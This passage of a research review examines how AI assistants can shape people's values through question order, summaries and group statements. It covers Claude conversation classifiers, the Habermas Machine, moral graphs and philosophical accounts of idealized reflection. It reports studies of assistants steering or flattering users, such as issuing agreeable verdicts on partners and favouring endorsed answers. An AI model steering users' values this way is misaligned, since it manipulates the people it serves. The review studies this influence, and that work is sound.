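An average can hide this kind of influence. Imagine 100 people who are torn over the same job offer. Half happen to mention the job first and half their partner, and the assistant leads each of them to favour whatever they mentioned first, so fifty accept and fifty decline. If the split would have been the same without an assistant, the directional effect is zero. But everyone would have decided differently if they had started with the other subject, so the order gap is 100 percentage points. An assistant could also push everyone towards the job by the same amount whatever the order, which would produce a directional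 effect but no order gap.

### What a classifier can find in real conversations

In all these experiments, the researchers set the topic. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for influence in conversations that people had with Claude for their own purposes. They call a value judgment distorted when it is not authentic to the person's own values. In their example, someone who cares about a forest has to decide whether to support a development that would clear it. The person knows the facts, but while talking with an AI they come under pressure, without noticing it, to put economic needs first, and they reach a judgment that doesn't reflect what matters to them.

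This definition assumes that the person has values of their own for a judgment to match. Even if they do, a transcript rarely shows what those values are. The researchers therefore rated the potential for distortion, which depends on how far a user hands moral judgment over to the AI:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify their values and offers several perspectives |
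| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |

The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the rest. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations reached the severe level for value judgments.

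Milder cases were more common, especially in personal matters. The researchers also rated the potential for distorted beliefs about reality and for actions that don't fit a person's values. In about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at least one of the three ratings was moderate or severe, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

In the conversations that scored moderate or severe for value judgments, Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "manipulative". Users had nearly always asked for a verdict and seldom disputed it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer an assistant that agrees with them.

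Sharma and colleagues confirmed no cases of distorted value judgments, but they could only have detected one if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. This method would miss people who adopted new priorities without noticing, and people who came to regret a decision but never went back to tell the AI.

The ratings are also fairly rough. The researchers report that the classifier came within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that contained a moderate or severe sign of any kind the researchers were looking for.

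Even a more accurate classifier would measure how much judgment people hand over, not how far a conversation shifts their values. Rahman and colleagues' thinking partner offered considerations on both sides and left the decision to the user, which closely matches the description of "none", yet it shifted the priorities people reported. Teng and colleagues' chatbot had instructions to ask questions and not to judge the user, so many of its conversations might also have passed as "none" or "mild". The low rate of severe cases is therefore not evidence that ordinary conversations leave people's values unchanged.

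The classification can also err in the other direction. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, people can defer to someone else without going against their own values. For example, a user who asks an assistant to judge every quarrel may get answers they would have reached anyway.

### Influence without a measure of order

None of these experiments randomly varied the order in which an assistant worked through a person's own conflicting values. Rahman and colleagues rotated the order of the dilemmas and questionnaires, but they did this to cancel out any effect of order. Within each conversation, the order of topics depended on both the model and the participant. The experiments show that AI assistants can influence the values people report, but they did not directly measure path dependence.

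Order effects in printed questionnaires give some reason to expect them in conversation too. But unlike a questionnaire, an assistant can return to an earlier answer and ask whether it still seems right. That might reduce the effect of order, or it might only give the assistant another chance to influence the outcome.

The transcripts from Rahman and colleagues' experiment might allow a rough first look at whether the order in which a model lists considerations has an effect. Everyone who discussed a given dilemma sent the same opening message, so nothing about the participant could affect which consideration the model listed first. If people whose model began with the career ended up with a more personal focus than people whose model began with the partner, that would be some evidence that order matters. It would not be conclusive, because a reply that begins with the career may also contain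 more about it. Each model's replies were also very similar across participants, so the order may hardly have varied.

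## AI systems that put values into words for people and groups

An assistant can also influence people by writing down what they care about. Suppose someone has told an assistant only that it would be wrong to push the man in front of the trolley. The assistant could summarize this as "You wouldn't kill one person to save five" or as "You wouldn't use one person's death to save others". Both fit what the person said. If the assistant then raises Switch and the person checks their answer against the summary, only the first version rules out diverting the trolley.

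This influence is separate from the order of questions. Two people could face the same questions in the same order, give the same answers and still get different summaries. In List's model, a summary the person accepts works like any other earlier judgment, so their later answers have to be consistent with it. But a summary is often more general than anything the person said, so more follows from it. It can also outlast the conversation, and someone who rereads it months later may have forgotten what they said.

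People can correct a summary that misdescribes them. They are less likely to notice that a different one would have fitted just as well.

### A profile drawn from a month of chat

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people react when an AI tells them what they value. Twenty people, with an average age of 23, texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend, and they did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages and rated themselves on a 57-question version of Schwartz's values questionnaire.

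In a long interview, they then saw the AI's account of them in three forms. The first was a map of the topics they had talked about, with evidence from their chats. The second was a set of answers that an AI had written in their name to questions such as whether community matters more than individual freedom. Participants rated each answer from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing how the AI had produced it. On questions they had written themselves, the average ratings were:

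- 4.8 for answers based on their chats
- 4.6 for answers based on their questionnaire
- 3.7 for answers based on random values
- 2.3 for answers meant to express the opposite of their views

People could usually tell a fair account from a false one, but they sometimes accepted both. One man gave the top rating both to an answer meant to match him and to its supposed opposite, because "they're not contradictory". If he had seen only one, he would have had no reason to object to it.

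The third form was a chart of the person's values, based on the AI's attempt to fill in the questionnaire for them. Its answers matched theirs exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time, but two sets of random answers on a six-point scale would come within one point 44% of the time. When participants compared the AI's chart with their own without knowing which was which, 15 preferred their own and five preferred the AI's. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to pick answers in the middle.

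Participants could also read the AI's reason for each answer, and some rejected its reasoning. One man called it "super forced" when the AI took his cheap kebab lunch as a sign that he didn't care about wealth. The AI concluded from a woman's shyness that avoiding shame was very important to her, but she said she didn't really care what other people thought.

Others deferred to the AI. The man who had accepted two opposite answers had rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2, because he had never brought it up. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, which means trusting a machine's output too readily. He may instead have learned something about himself, since people can overstate how much they care about things they never think about, and the interview doesn't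 show which explanation is right.

People answered the questionnaire before the interview, so it recorded what they thought of their values before the AI described them. But Yun and colleagues don't report giving it again afterwards, which would have shown whether the AI's account changed people's answers. Everyone saw the three forms in the same order, and Yun and colleagues say each one affected how people judged the next. To measure the effect of wording, they could have drawn two equally well-supported profiles from the same chats and shown each to half the participants.

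A profile can also turn a passing mood into a lasting description. Yun and colleagues give the example of a participant who chatted during a stressful exam period. If an assistant stores a profile from those weeks and uses it in later advice, the person may come to see themselves as the profile describes them.

### Value cards and the moral graph

An earlier project had people approve the wording of their values before anyone used it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to combine many people's values into a guide for training AI models. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests that a user might make to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the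 participant about how an AI should respond.

If someone answered with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it themselves, or whom they admired for living by it. These questions were meant to find out what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The interviewer then wrote a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of the things the person pays attention to, leaving out purely practical ones. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second reflects a value. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

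Next, GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards where the second might improve on the first, and wrote stories about fictional people who moved from the first value to the second. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most people said yes, the second value counted as wiser than the first in that context. Participants agreed, for example, that helping users put their own understanding into words is wiser than giving them a list of different viewpoints.

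The result was a moral graph of 85 values with 100 links between them. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, a web search algorithm, which here ranks a value highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. The graph contained only one small cycle, which is surprising for such divisive topics.

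This may be partly because the cards leave out what people disagree about. One card from the abortion interviews is about encouraging the person to make her own choice, and another is about helping her find people with more life experience. A chatbot could easily do both. But neither card addresses whether abortion is wrong, and a participant who arrived with a firm view on that will leave with it. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such conflicts are often illusory because a slogan isn't really a value. That may be fair when the goal is to guide a chatbot. But when someone is trying to resolve a conflict in their own views, dismissing one side as a slogan would remove it from the record without resolving the conflict.

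The stories may also have made the graph tidier. GPT-4 wrote each one to make moving from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, and a skilled writer could probably make many of the reverse moves look wise too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing stories in both directions for the same two values and showing each to a different group of participants. If most people in each group approved of the move they were shown, the graph would partly reflect GPT-4's choice of direction.

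The order in which people joined could also affect the result. GPT-4 kept writing stories as people took part, and each participant saw the three stories closest to their own card. The stories they voted on therefore depended on how the interviewer had worded their value and on which cards already existed. The case study reports a single graph, so it doesn't show whether the same people would have produced a similar one if they had joined in a different order.

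Later work has extended the idea more than it has tested these points. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the moral graph as an early example of "thick models of value", structured descriptions that are meant to keep their meaning as they pass between people, AI systems and institutions. If the descriptions do keep their meaning, the first wording of a value matters even more, because every later user will be working from that wording.

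### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine writes statements for groups. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it to find common ground on political questions, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

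1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election. Its voting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
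5. The group members see the leading candidates and rank them themselves. The same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and selects among them in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

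The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most were volunteers from an online research platform, but 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the population.

In 75 groups, both the machine and a group member acting as mediator wrote statements, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer, though people still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

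### How far opinions moved

Deliberation with the machine also brought people's opinions closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. In the three main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change, so learning what others think doesn't explain the effect by itself. The machine may not be essential, since opinions also converged when a human mediator's statement won.

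Participants' reports suggest that the wording had an effect of its own. In 60% of rounds, they said their view had not changed, yet in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. If both figures cover the same rounds, then in at least 27% of them people preferred the group's wording while reporting no change of mind. The statement may simply have been better written. But someone who later rereads it to recall what they think will be relying on a text that the machine wrote to win the agreement of four other people as well.

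The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. Tessler and colleagues measured this by converting the texts into numbers that showed how far each one leaned towards either side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques. Even so, people's opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

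### Where the first draft could matter

Several steps could produce a different statement from the same opinions.

| Step | What could change the result | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the opinions | Their order in the prompt | Studies of AI summaries report that order matters |
| The model drafts candidates | Which compromises it happens to propose | The system removed exact duplicates but had no special way to ensure variety |
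| The second model predicts rankings | Misreading someone's opinion | Removing this step made the statements less popular |
| People criticize the winner | Which draft they respond to | No variation of the first draft in the main experiments |
| The model revises | Whether it sees the critiques | People preferred revisions that used them |

The last check comes closest to rerunning the process. Tessler and colleagues worried that people might prefer revised statements only because they had put more effort into them. They therefore had 245 people write critiques, then compare statements the machine generated with and without those critiques. People preferred the statements generated with the critiques, so the critiques did improve the result. But this doesn't show what would have happened if the group had started from a different draft. People criticize the draft they are shown, and a compromise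 that narrowly lost the first vote may never be considered again.

The citizens' assembly offers indirect evidence, because all its groups discussed the same nine questions. Opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. This pattern would be surprising if the result depended entirely on chance differences between first drafts. But the same model wrote every group's drafts, so a slant in the model could also have moved the groups in one direction. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how its members' opinions moved. That is reassuring, but their measure captured only which side a statement favoured. It could miss a statement that took no side but described prison as a cost to taxpayers instead of a protection for victims.

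Researchers have studied the effect of opinion order more directly in ordinary AI summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and tested how well 18 models summarized them. The models tended to under-represent minority views, and the study identified order bias among their other faults. The researchers also had five models summarize the same opinions three times each to capture chance variation. This repeated the drafting step, but nobody showed the different summaries to the people who had written the opinions to see whether their views would then diverge. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that such sensitivity to order raises questions of fairness when policymakers rely on a summary of thousands of contributions. Shuffling the opinions before each summary would stop any one person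 from always coming first, but someone would still have to compare the results to learn how much the order matters.

### Agreement in a group and consistency in a person

Agreement between people is different from consistency within one person's views. Each minister in List's example has consistent views, but the majority's views on spending and taxes contradict each other. The Habermas Machine handles one question at a time, so it could write a popular statement on each of those issues without anyone noticing that the statements conflict.

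The reverse can also happen, as when someone moves towards their group's view that fewer people should be in prison but still believes that courts should give longer sentences for most crimes. The group then agrees more, but this person's own views conflict in a new way. Tessler and colleagues measured positions on separate questions, so their results don't show whether anyone's views as a whole became more or less consistent.

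People can also endorse a statement without settling the conflict it describes. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have approved of a group statement because it fairly described their disagreement. This is a reasonable outcome for a group, which can then vote. A person who writes "I value both my career and my relationship" also has an accurate summary, but they still have to decide whether to accept a job offer that puts the two in conflict.

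### Criticisms and later work

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several objections to making consensus the goal. Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas did not want deliberation organized around reaching consensus, and that optimizing for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in an idea of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection by saying that a statement can report several views and that disagreement may remain. But the machine still selects statements by how much people are likely to approve of them, so a draft that states a disagreement sharply may lose to one that plays it down.

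Another criticism is that participants never talk to each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up to the original study, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that private mediation protects people from social pressure but largely gives up the trust and empathy they can build face to face. They leave open whether a proposal can last without that trust, and suggest that a human mediator could start from the machine's drafts. The mediator might catch a slanted draft, but would still be working from the machine's wording.

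The follow-up also proposes showing people the rankings the system predicts for them, so that they can correct mistakes. This could help people whose opinions the model misreads, such as those who write in non-standard English, but it wouldn't help with a compromise the model never drafted.

For large groups, the 2026 paper suggests working in stages. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, the machine would find common ground at each table, and then it would combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but the result might depend on how they are seated, as it can with simple majority voting. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and four of them support a plan. If two supporters sit at each of two tables, the plan wins at two of the three tables. If one table has two supporters and the others have one each, it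 loses at two. The machine looks for common ground instead of counting votes, but it would also pass on only part of what each table said. Running the process again with different seating would show how much the seating matters.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, their opinions will be missing from the first draft and the critiques.

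*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because most people don't have time to read drafts and write critiques. People using the Habermas Machine can object to a draft they dislike, but a Habermolt representative has to judge drafts from the information it already has about the person. A poor first description of someone's values could therefore affect every later round unless that person checks what the representative says for them.

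## Whether there is a right result that a helper could distort

Sharma and colleagues call a value judgment distorted if it is not authentic to the person's own values. This assumes the person's values settle the question. Suppose the person with the job offer would accept if the conversation began with the promotion, decline if it began with their partner, and be content either way. Steering is any influence on the endpoint, so a facilitator who begins with the promotion has steered them. Whether the facilitator has also distorted their judgment depends on what, if anything, made one answer right.

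### What a better-informed self would want

People sometimes want things that are bad for them. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) gives the example of someone who wants a strong drug because they don't know its long-term effects. Many philosophers have therefore identified a person's good with what they would want if they were better informed. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic.

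In 1986, Peter Railton treated the better-informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want in their actual situation. The adviser might enjoy expensive wine but not recommend it to someone who can't taste the difference. In 1994, Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action, on which people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do. He also held that fully rational people would all agree about what to do in the same circumstances.

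These theories explain how someone can be content with a decision and still be wrong about their own good. If a facilitator never mentions that the new job involves constant travel, the person may happily accept it only because they don't know about the travel. The facilitator has then led them away from what their adviser would want, whether or not the person approves of the decision.

Path dependence is a problem for these theories because a person may have more than one possible adviser. If the adviser who learned about the career first would say "accept" and the one who learned about the partner first would say "decline", the person can't tell from the theory which to follow. The problem is most serious for Smith's version, because he thought that claims about reasons presuppose agreement among fully rational people. If such people would still disagree, there are no such reasons.

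Even the same facts in the same order can have different effects. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that one can present a fact in many ways, such as in words or pictures, and that a person's desires may depend on which presentation they get. A facilitator could present a move to another city with a table of flight times or with a picture of the partner eating alone, and both could be accurate. Using every presentation doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how long to spend on each. Brandt's procedure is also less free of values than it may seem. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that the procedure favours analysis and self-scrutiny over intuition and spontaneity, though the paper accepts some such assumptions as necessary for rational discussion.

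### Trying out every possible life

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that the idea of a fully informed adviser fails when the choice is between whole lives. A description may not convey what it is like to raise a child or live in a monastery, so the adviser may have to experience each life. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines Sobel's argument about the two ways of doing this.

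If the adviser lived the lives one after another and remembered each, earlier lives would affect how later ones feel. Someone who has already been a concert pianist can't experience a first piano lesson as a beginner does, so the adviser's opinion of a life could depend on the order in which they lived them. If the adviser instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, earlier lives wouldn't affect later ones. But the adviser's judgments from inside different lives might conflict, and the theory doesn't say which should prevail.

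Rosati doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains that a person can compare licorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no stable character left on which to base a preference.

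Rosati also asked why the actual person should care what the adviser wants. Suppose the person freely points out friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, but the person may have none and so may be unmoved by the advice. Norlin compares such advice to telling someone who hates chocolate to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want them to.

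Philosophers have offered several replies:

- Stephen Campbell suggested that the adviser compare lives in pairs and use points to settle ties and circular rankings. He wanted the ranking to be accurate but not perfectly precise, as when people compare ice creams.
- Anton Tupa argued that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it.
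- Gerald Beaulieu argued that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate conflicting points of view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also counts a person's ideals among their motivations, so that the theory can address what kind of person to be.
- Norlin pointed out that Rosati's arguments don't affect theories that require only as much information as the person is capable of taking in.

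Tupa's reply would remove the order of experiences, but only if the descriptions include everything that matters. Campbell's method, like any scoring rule, can give different winners under different points systems. Comparing options in pairs may also change how good each one seems. Jian (2025) argues in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* that contrast with a competing option can distort a person's judgment of the option itself. Norlin's proposal is more realistic, but a person who can take in only some of the facts will still learn some before others or miss some entirely.

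Gwern replies that Sobel expects too much, because an adviser who sometimes makes mistakes could still be useful. The reply is convincing if the adviser is only a guide to the person's good. But if the adviser's verdict is what makes something good for the person, there is nothing for the adviser to be mistaken about.

David Enoch made a related objection in 2005 with the example of a watch. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and nobody would have this reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's reactions determine what is good for them, it is unclear why those reactions should need ideal conditions. A defender of ideal conditions could answer that people themselves don't want to act on false beliefs. That is a good reason to correct their false beliefs,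 but it doesn't favour presenting true facts in one order over another.

Shemmer describes a case in which a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer proposes that an adviser should recommend only what the actual person could reasonably accept, at least in principle. If the person can't follow the justification, someone they have good reason to trust must be able to. Otherwise the recommendation "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition".

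One could apply this test to a facilitator without first finding a uniquely correct endpoint. The person could accept that the facilitator started with the job because they had asked about it, but not because people who start there usually take the job, unless they wanted help talking themselves into it. Shemmer finds, though, that the only workable version of Railton's account no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by "well-being".

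### Acting only where the predictions agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what a future AI far more capable than people should do on their behalf. In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, what he would want if he knew where the diamond was, is box B.

Predicting what Fred would want gets harder when he would have to learn new ideas or change as a person. Yudkowsky uses three measures of this difficulty. Spread is how unpredictable or random the result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A result that depends on which argument someone hears first would have a large spread.

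In Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where the different ways people might develop lead to similar wishes (convergence) and people agree with one another, taking into account how strongly they hold their views (coherence). Where people's future is unpredictable, the AI would keep their options open, wait for them to decide and "not try to decide itself", as Yudkowsky puts it in a passage quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page.

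The AI would need more agreement to promote something than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can understand today. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill their lives with cheesecake now.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the idea to someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, work out which the person would enjoy most, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. The helper could also predict what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If the predicted request "varies wildly" with how one explains the problem, Arbital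 recommends going back to one of the other methods. This sensibly treats path dependence as a warning not to rely on the prediction. But the other methods can also lead to different pizzas, and the helper still has to choose among them.

Yudkowsky therefore thinks a helper goes wrong when it acts on a prediction about the person's values that is too uncertain or too remote from the person. The person's current approval doesn't always make an action right. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and he would later be horrified at having wanted this. But Yudkowsky gives human helpers much less freedom to overrule a friend. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another and too ready to interfere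 for someone's own good.

### Who chooses the kind of reflection

Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on the limits of idealized values, argues that this doesn't pick out a single procedure. People's values are a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits, with no hidden list of goals that a good procedure could preserve. The procedure is supposed to determine what they value, so they can't choose it by checking whether it gets their values right.

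Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards would say it had shown them a better way to live. Should their ideal reflection include reading the novel? Carlsmith considers three ways to answer such questions.

One way to choose a procedure for reflection is to look for one that is best whatever the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, but it doesn't tell people how to settle conflicts between their values, and learning the same things in a different order may leave them with very different values. A second way is to use the procedure the person now favours, but they may be torn between procedures too, and this approach gives them no way to discover that they favour a bad one. A third is to use the procedure they would favour after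 ideal reflection, which is circular unless someone has already said what ideal reflection is.

Requiring the person to approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help, because someone who brainwashed them into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them see the brainwashing as enlightenment. A facilitator therefore can't show that it did no harm merely by asking whether the person is happy with the result.

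Carlsmith also discusses testing whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could convince someone of anything is a dubious source of values. The test counts against a facilitator who can get people to favour any option by mentioning it first. But it also counts against the way people grow attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, which few would call manipulation. And it doesn't count against the novel, which works only because of its content.

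Perhaps most reasonable procedures for reflecting on one's values would lead to similar values in the end. One argument for assuming so is that someone who ignores reflection could miss the right answer if the procedures agree, while following one loses nothing if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that people with firm convictions do have something to lose, because if the procedures disagree, they could give up what they care about for an endpoint that is no better than any other.

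Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers but must decide which to trust, and that they partly create their values by doing so. On this view, a facilitator who tells someone "this is what you really value" may be presenting a choice as a discovery. That can be wrong even if the person agrees and stays happy with the result, because they never learned that they had a choice. Carlsmith's view is less clear about ordinary conversations, where hardly anyone decides how to reflect. Someone who answers an assistant's questions in turn has not chosen to trust the order in which they were asked.

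### If some endpoints are simply mistaken

Realists about value hold that some value judgments are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Non-naturalist realists such as Enoch add that these truths are more than facts about the natural world, a position Carlsmith describes in *The despair of normative realism bot*. If pushing the man off the bridge is wrong in this sense, someone who concludes otherwise is mistaken, however carefully they reflected. On this view, there is a right answer even if path dependence keeps people from finding it.

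The order in which people consider cases can seriously threaten their ability to reach the right result. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, the share of participants who rated Push and Switch alike was 21 percentage points higher when Push came first. If the two groups were otherwise similar, at least 21% of people would have answered differently in the other order. For a realist who thinks there is a fact about whether the cases are morally alike, each of these people is wrong in one of the two orders, though the data don't show which.

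For a realist, steering distorts someone's values if it leads them to a false conclusion, even if they endorse it. If a facilitator chooses an order of arguments that leads someone to the truth, but another order would have convinced them just as firmly of a falsehood, they are right only by luck. A facilitator who is sure of the right answer should remember that its own view may also depend on the order in which it encountered the arguments.

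Realists don't have to think every question has an answer independent of the person. Sobel, in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, notes that a sensible objectivist will accept that the best flavour of ice cream depends partly on which one a person prefers. The job offer may fall between ice cream and the man on the bridge. A realist could hold that deceiving the partner about the move would be wrong, but that no fact determines how much this person should care about a career. Path dependence about the career would then remain even for someone who knew every moral truth.

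Sharon Street argued in 2006 that realists have trouble explaining how people could know independent moral truths. Evolution has strongly influenced what people value. If it did so without regard to these truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to match them. If realists say instead that evolution favoured ancestors who grasped these truths, their explanation is scientifically poor, because it is simpler to suppose that certain values helped people survive and reproduce. Realists can reply that reflection corrects inherited errors, but Street objects that people reflect using other values that evolution has also influenced.

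In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how such arguments affect several technical approaches to giving AI systems good values. They favour a moral parliament, in which rival moral views each have some influence on the decision. This avoids relying on a single endpoint, but someone has to decide which views to include and how much influence each gets.

### Settling a question by making a commitment

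Street herself defends a form of constructivism, on which what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values together with the facts. If she is right, there is no moral truth outside a person's point of view that a facilitator could lead them away from, but the person can still be wrong about what their values imply.

When someone's values conflict, Street gives priority to those they hold most deeply. Someone might be far surer that pushing is wrong than that diverting is permissible or that the cases are alike. If a facilitator asks about Push last and holds them to their earlier answers, they will give up their deepest conviction to keep two weaker ones. This is a mistake by the standards they started with. If they then accept the new view wholeheartedly, their new values will support the change, so the objection has to appeal to their earlier values.

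If a person holds all three judgments equally deeply, their point of view may not determine which one to give up. Constructivists can accept that there is no right answer yet. In that case, a facilitator who influences the choice doesn't lead the person away from their values, but may still take away a decision that was theirs to make.

Ruth Chang has a theory of how people can settle such questions. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Suppose the person can't say that either the new job or the old one is better. If the jobs were equally good, an extra $100 a year should make the new one better, so if it doesn't, they weren't equal. More information may not help, because the person may already know everything relevant.

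According to Chang, a person can then commit to one of the options, such as a career or a relationship, and the commitment itself gives them a new reason to choose it. That option becomes the one they have most reason to pursue. Critics find it odd that people could create reasons at will, since that would apparently let them justify anything. Chang limits this power to cases where the other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can make cruelty right by committing to it.

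Chang contrasts people who commit with drifters, who let circumstances or other people's approval decide. This gives her an account of what can go wrong when two endpoints are equally defensible. If an assistant keeps building on the person's first remark about the promotion until the move seems settled, the person may have drifted into it. They may say afterwards that they are happy with the decision without having committed to it. They could still commit later, which would make the new life theirs but would not mean that they had chosen it freely at the start. An observer would also find it hard to tell commitment from drift, because a drifter can sincerely say "I decided to go".

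### If only the common ground is settled

One can also accept that reflection could lead a person to several different sets of values and say that only what these sets have in common is determinate. Philosophers often treat vague words this way. A man with no hair is bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line, but whether a man with thinning hair is bald may depend on where one draws it. Likewise, a value judgment would be determinately right for someone if every acceptable path of reflection led to it, determinately wrong if every such path led to its denial, and otherwise unsettled.

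One reader of Gwern's summary used this idea to answer Sobel. If some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither life is better for that person, and a theory of well-being shouldn't imply that one is. Carlsmith similarly notes that none of his plausible idealized selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things.

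Like the set of judgments that survive every minimal repair, this common ground may be small. In the trolley example, it includes only the conclusion that at least one of the three original judgments must be given up. On this view, a helper can therefore tell someone that their judgments conflict, but not that their values require a particular way of resolving the conflict.

A helper clearly distorts someone's values by leading them to an endpoint that no acceptable path reaches. If the helper only influences which of the acceptable endpoints they choose, the result isn't mistaken, but the helper would be mistaken to tell them it was the only answer consistent with their values.

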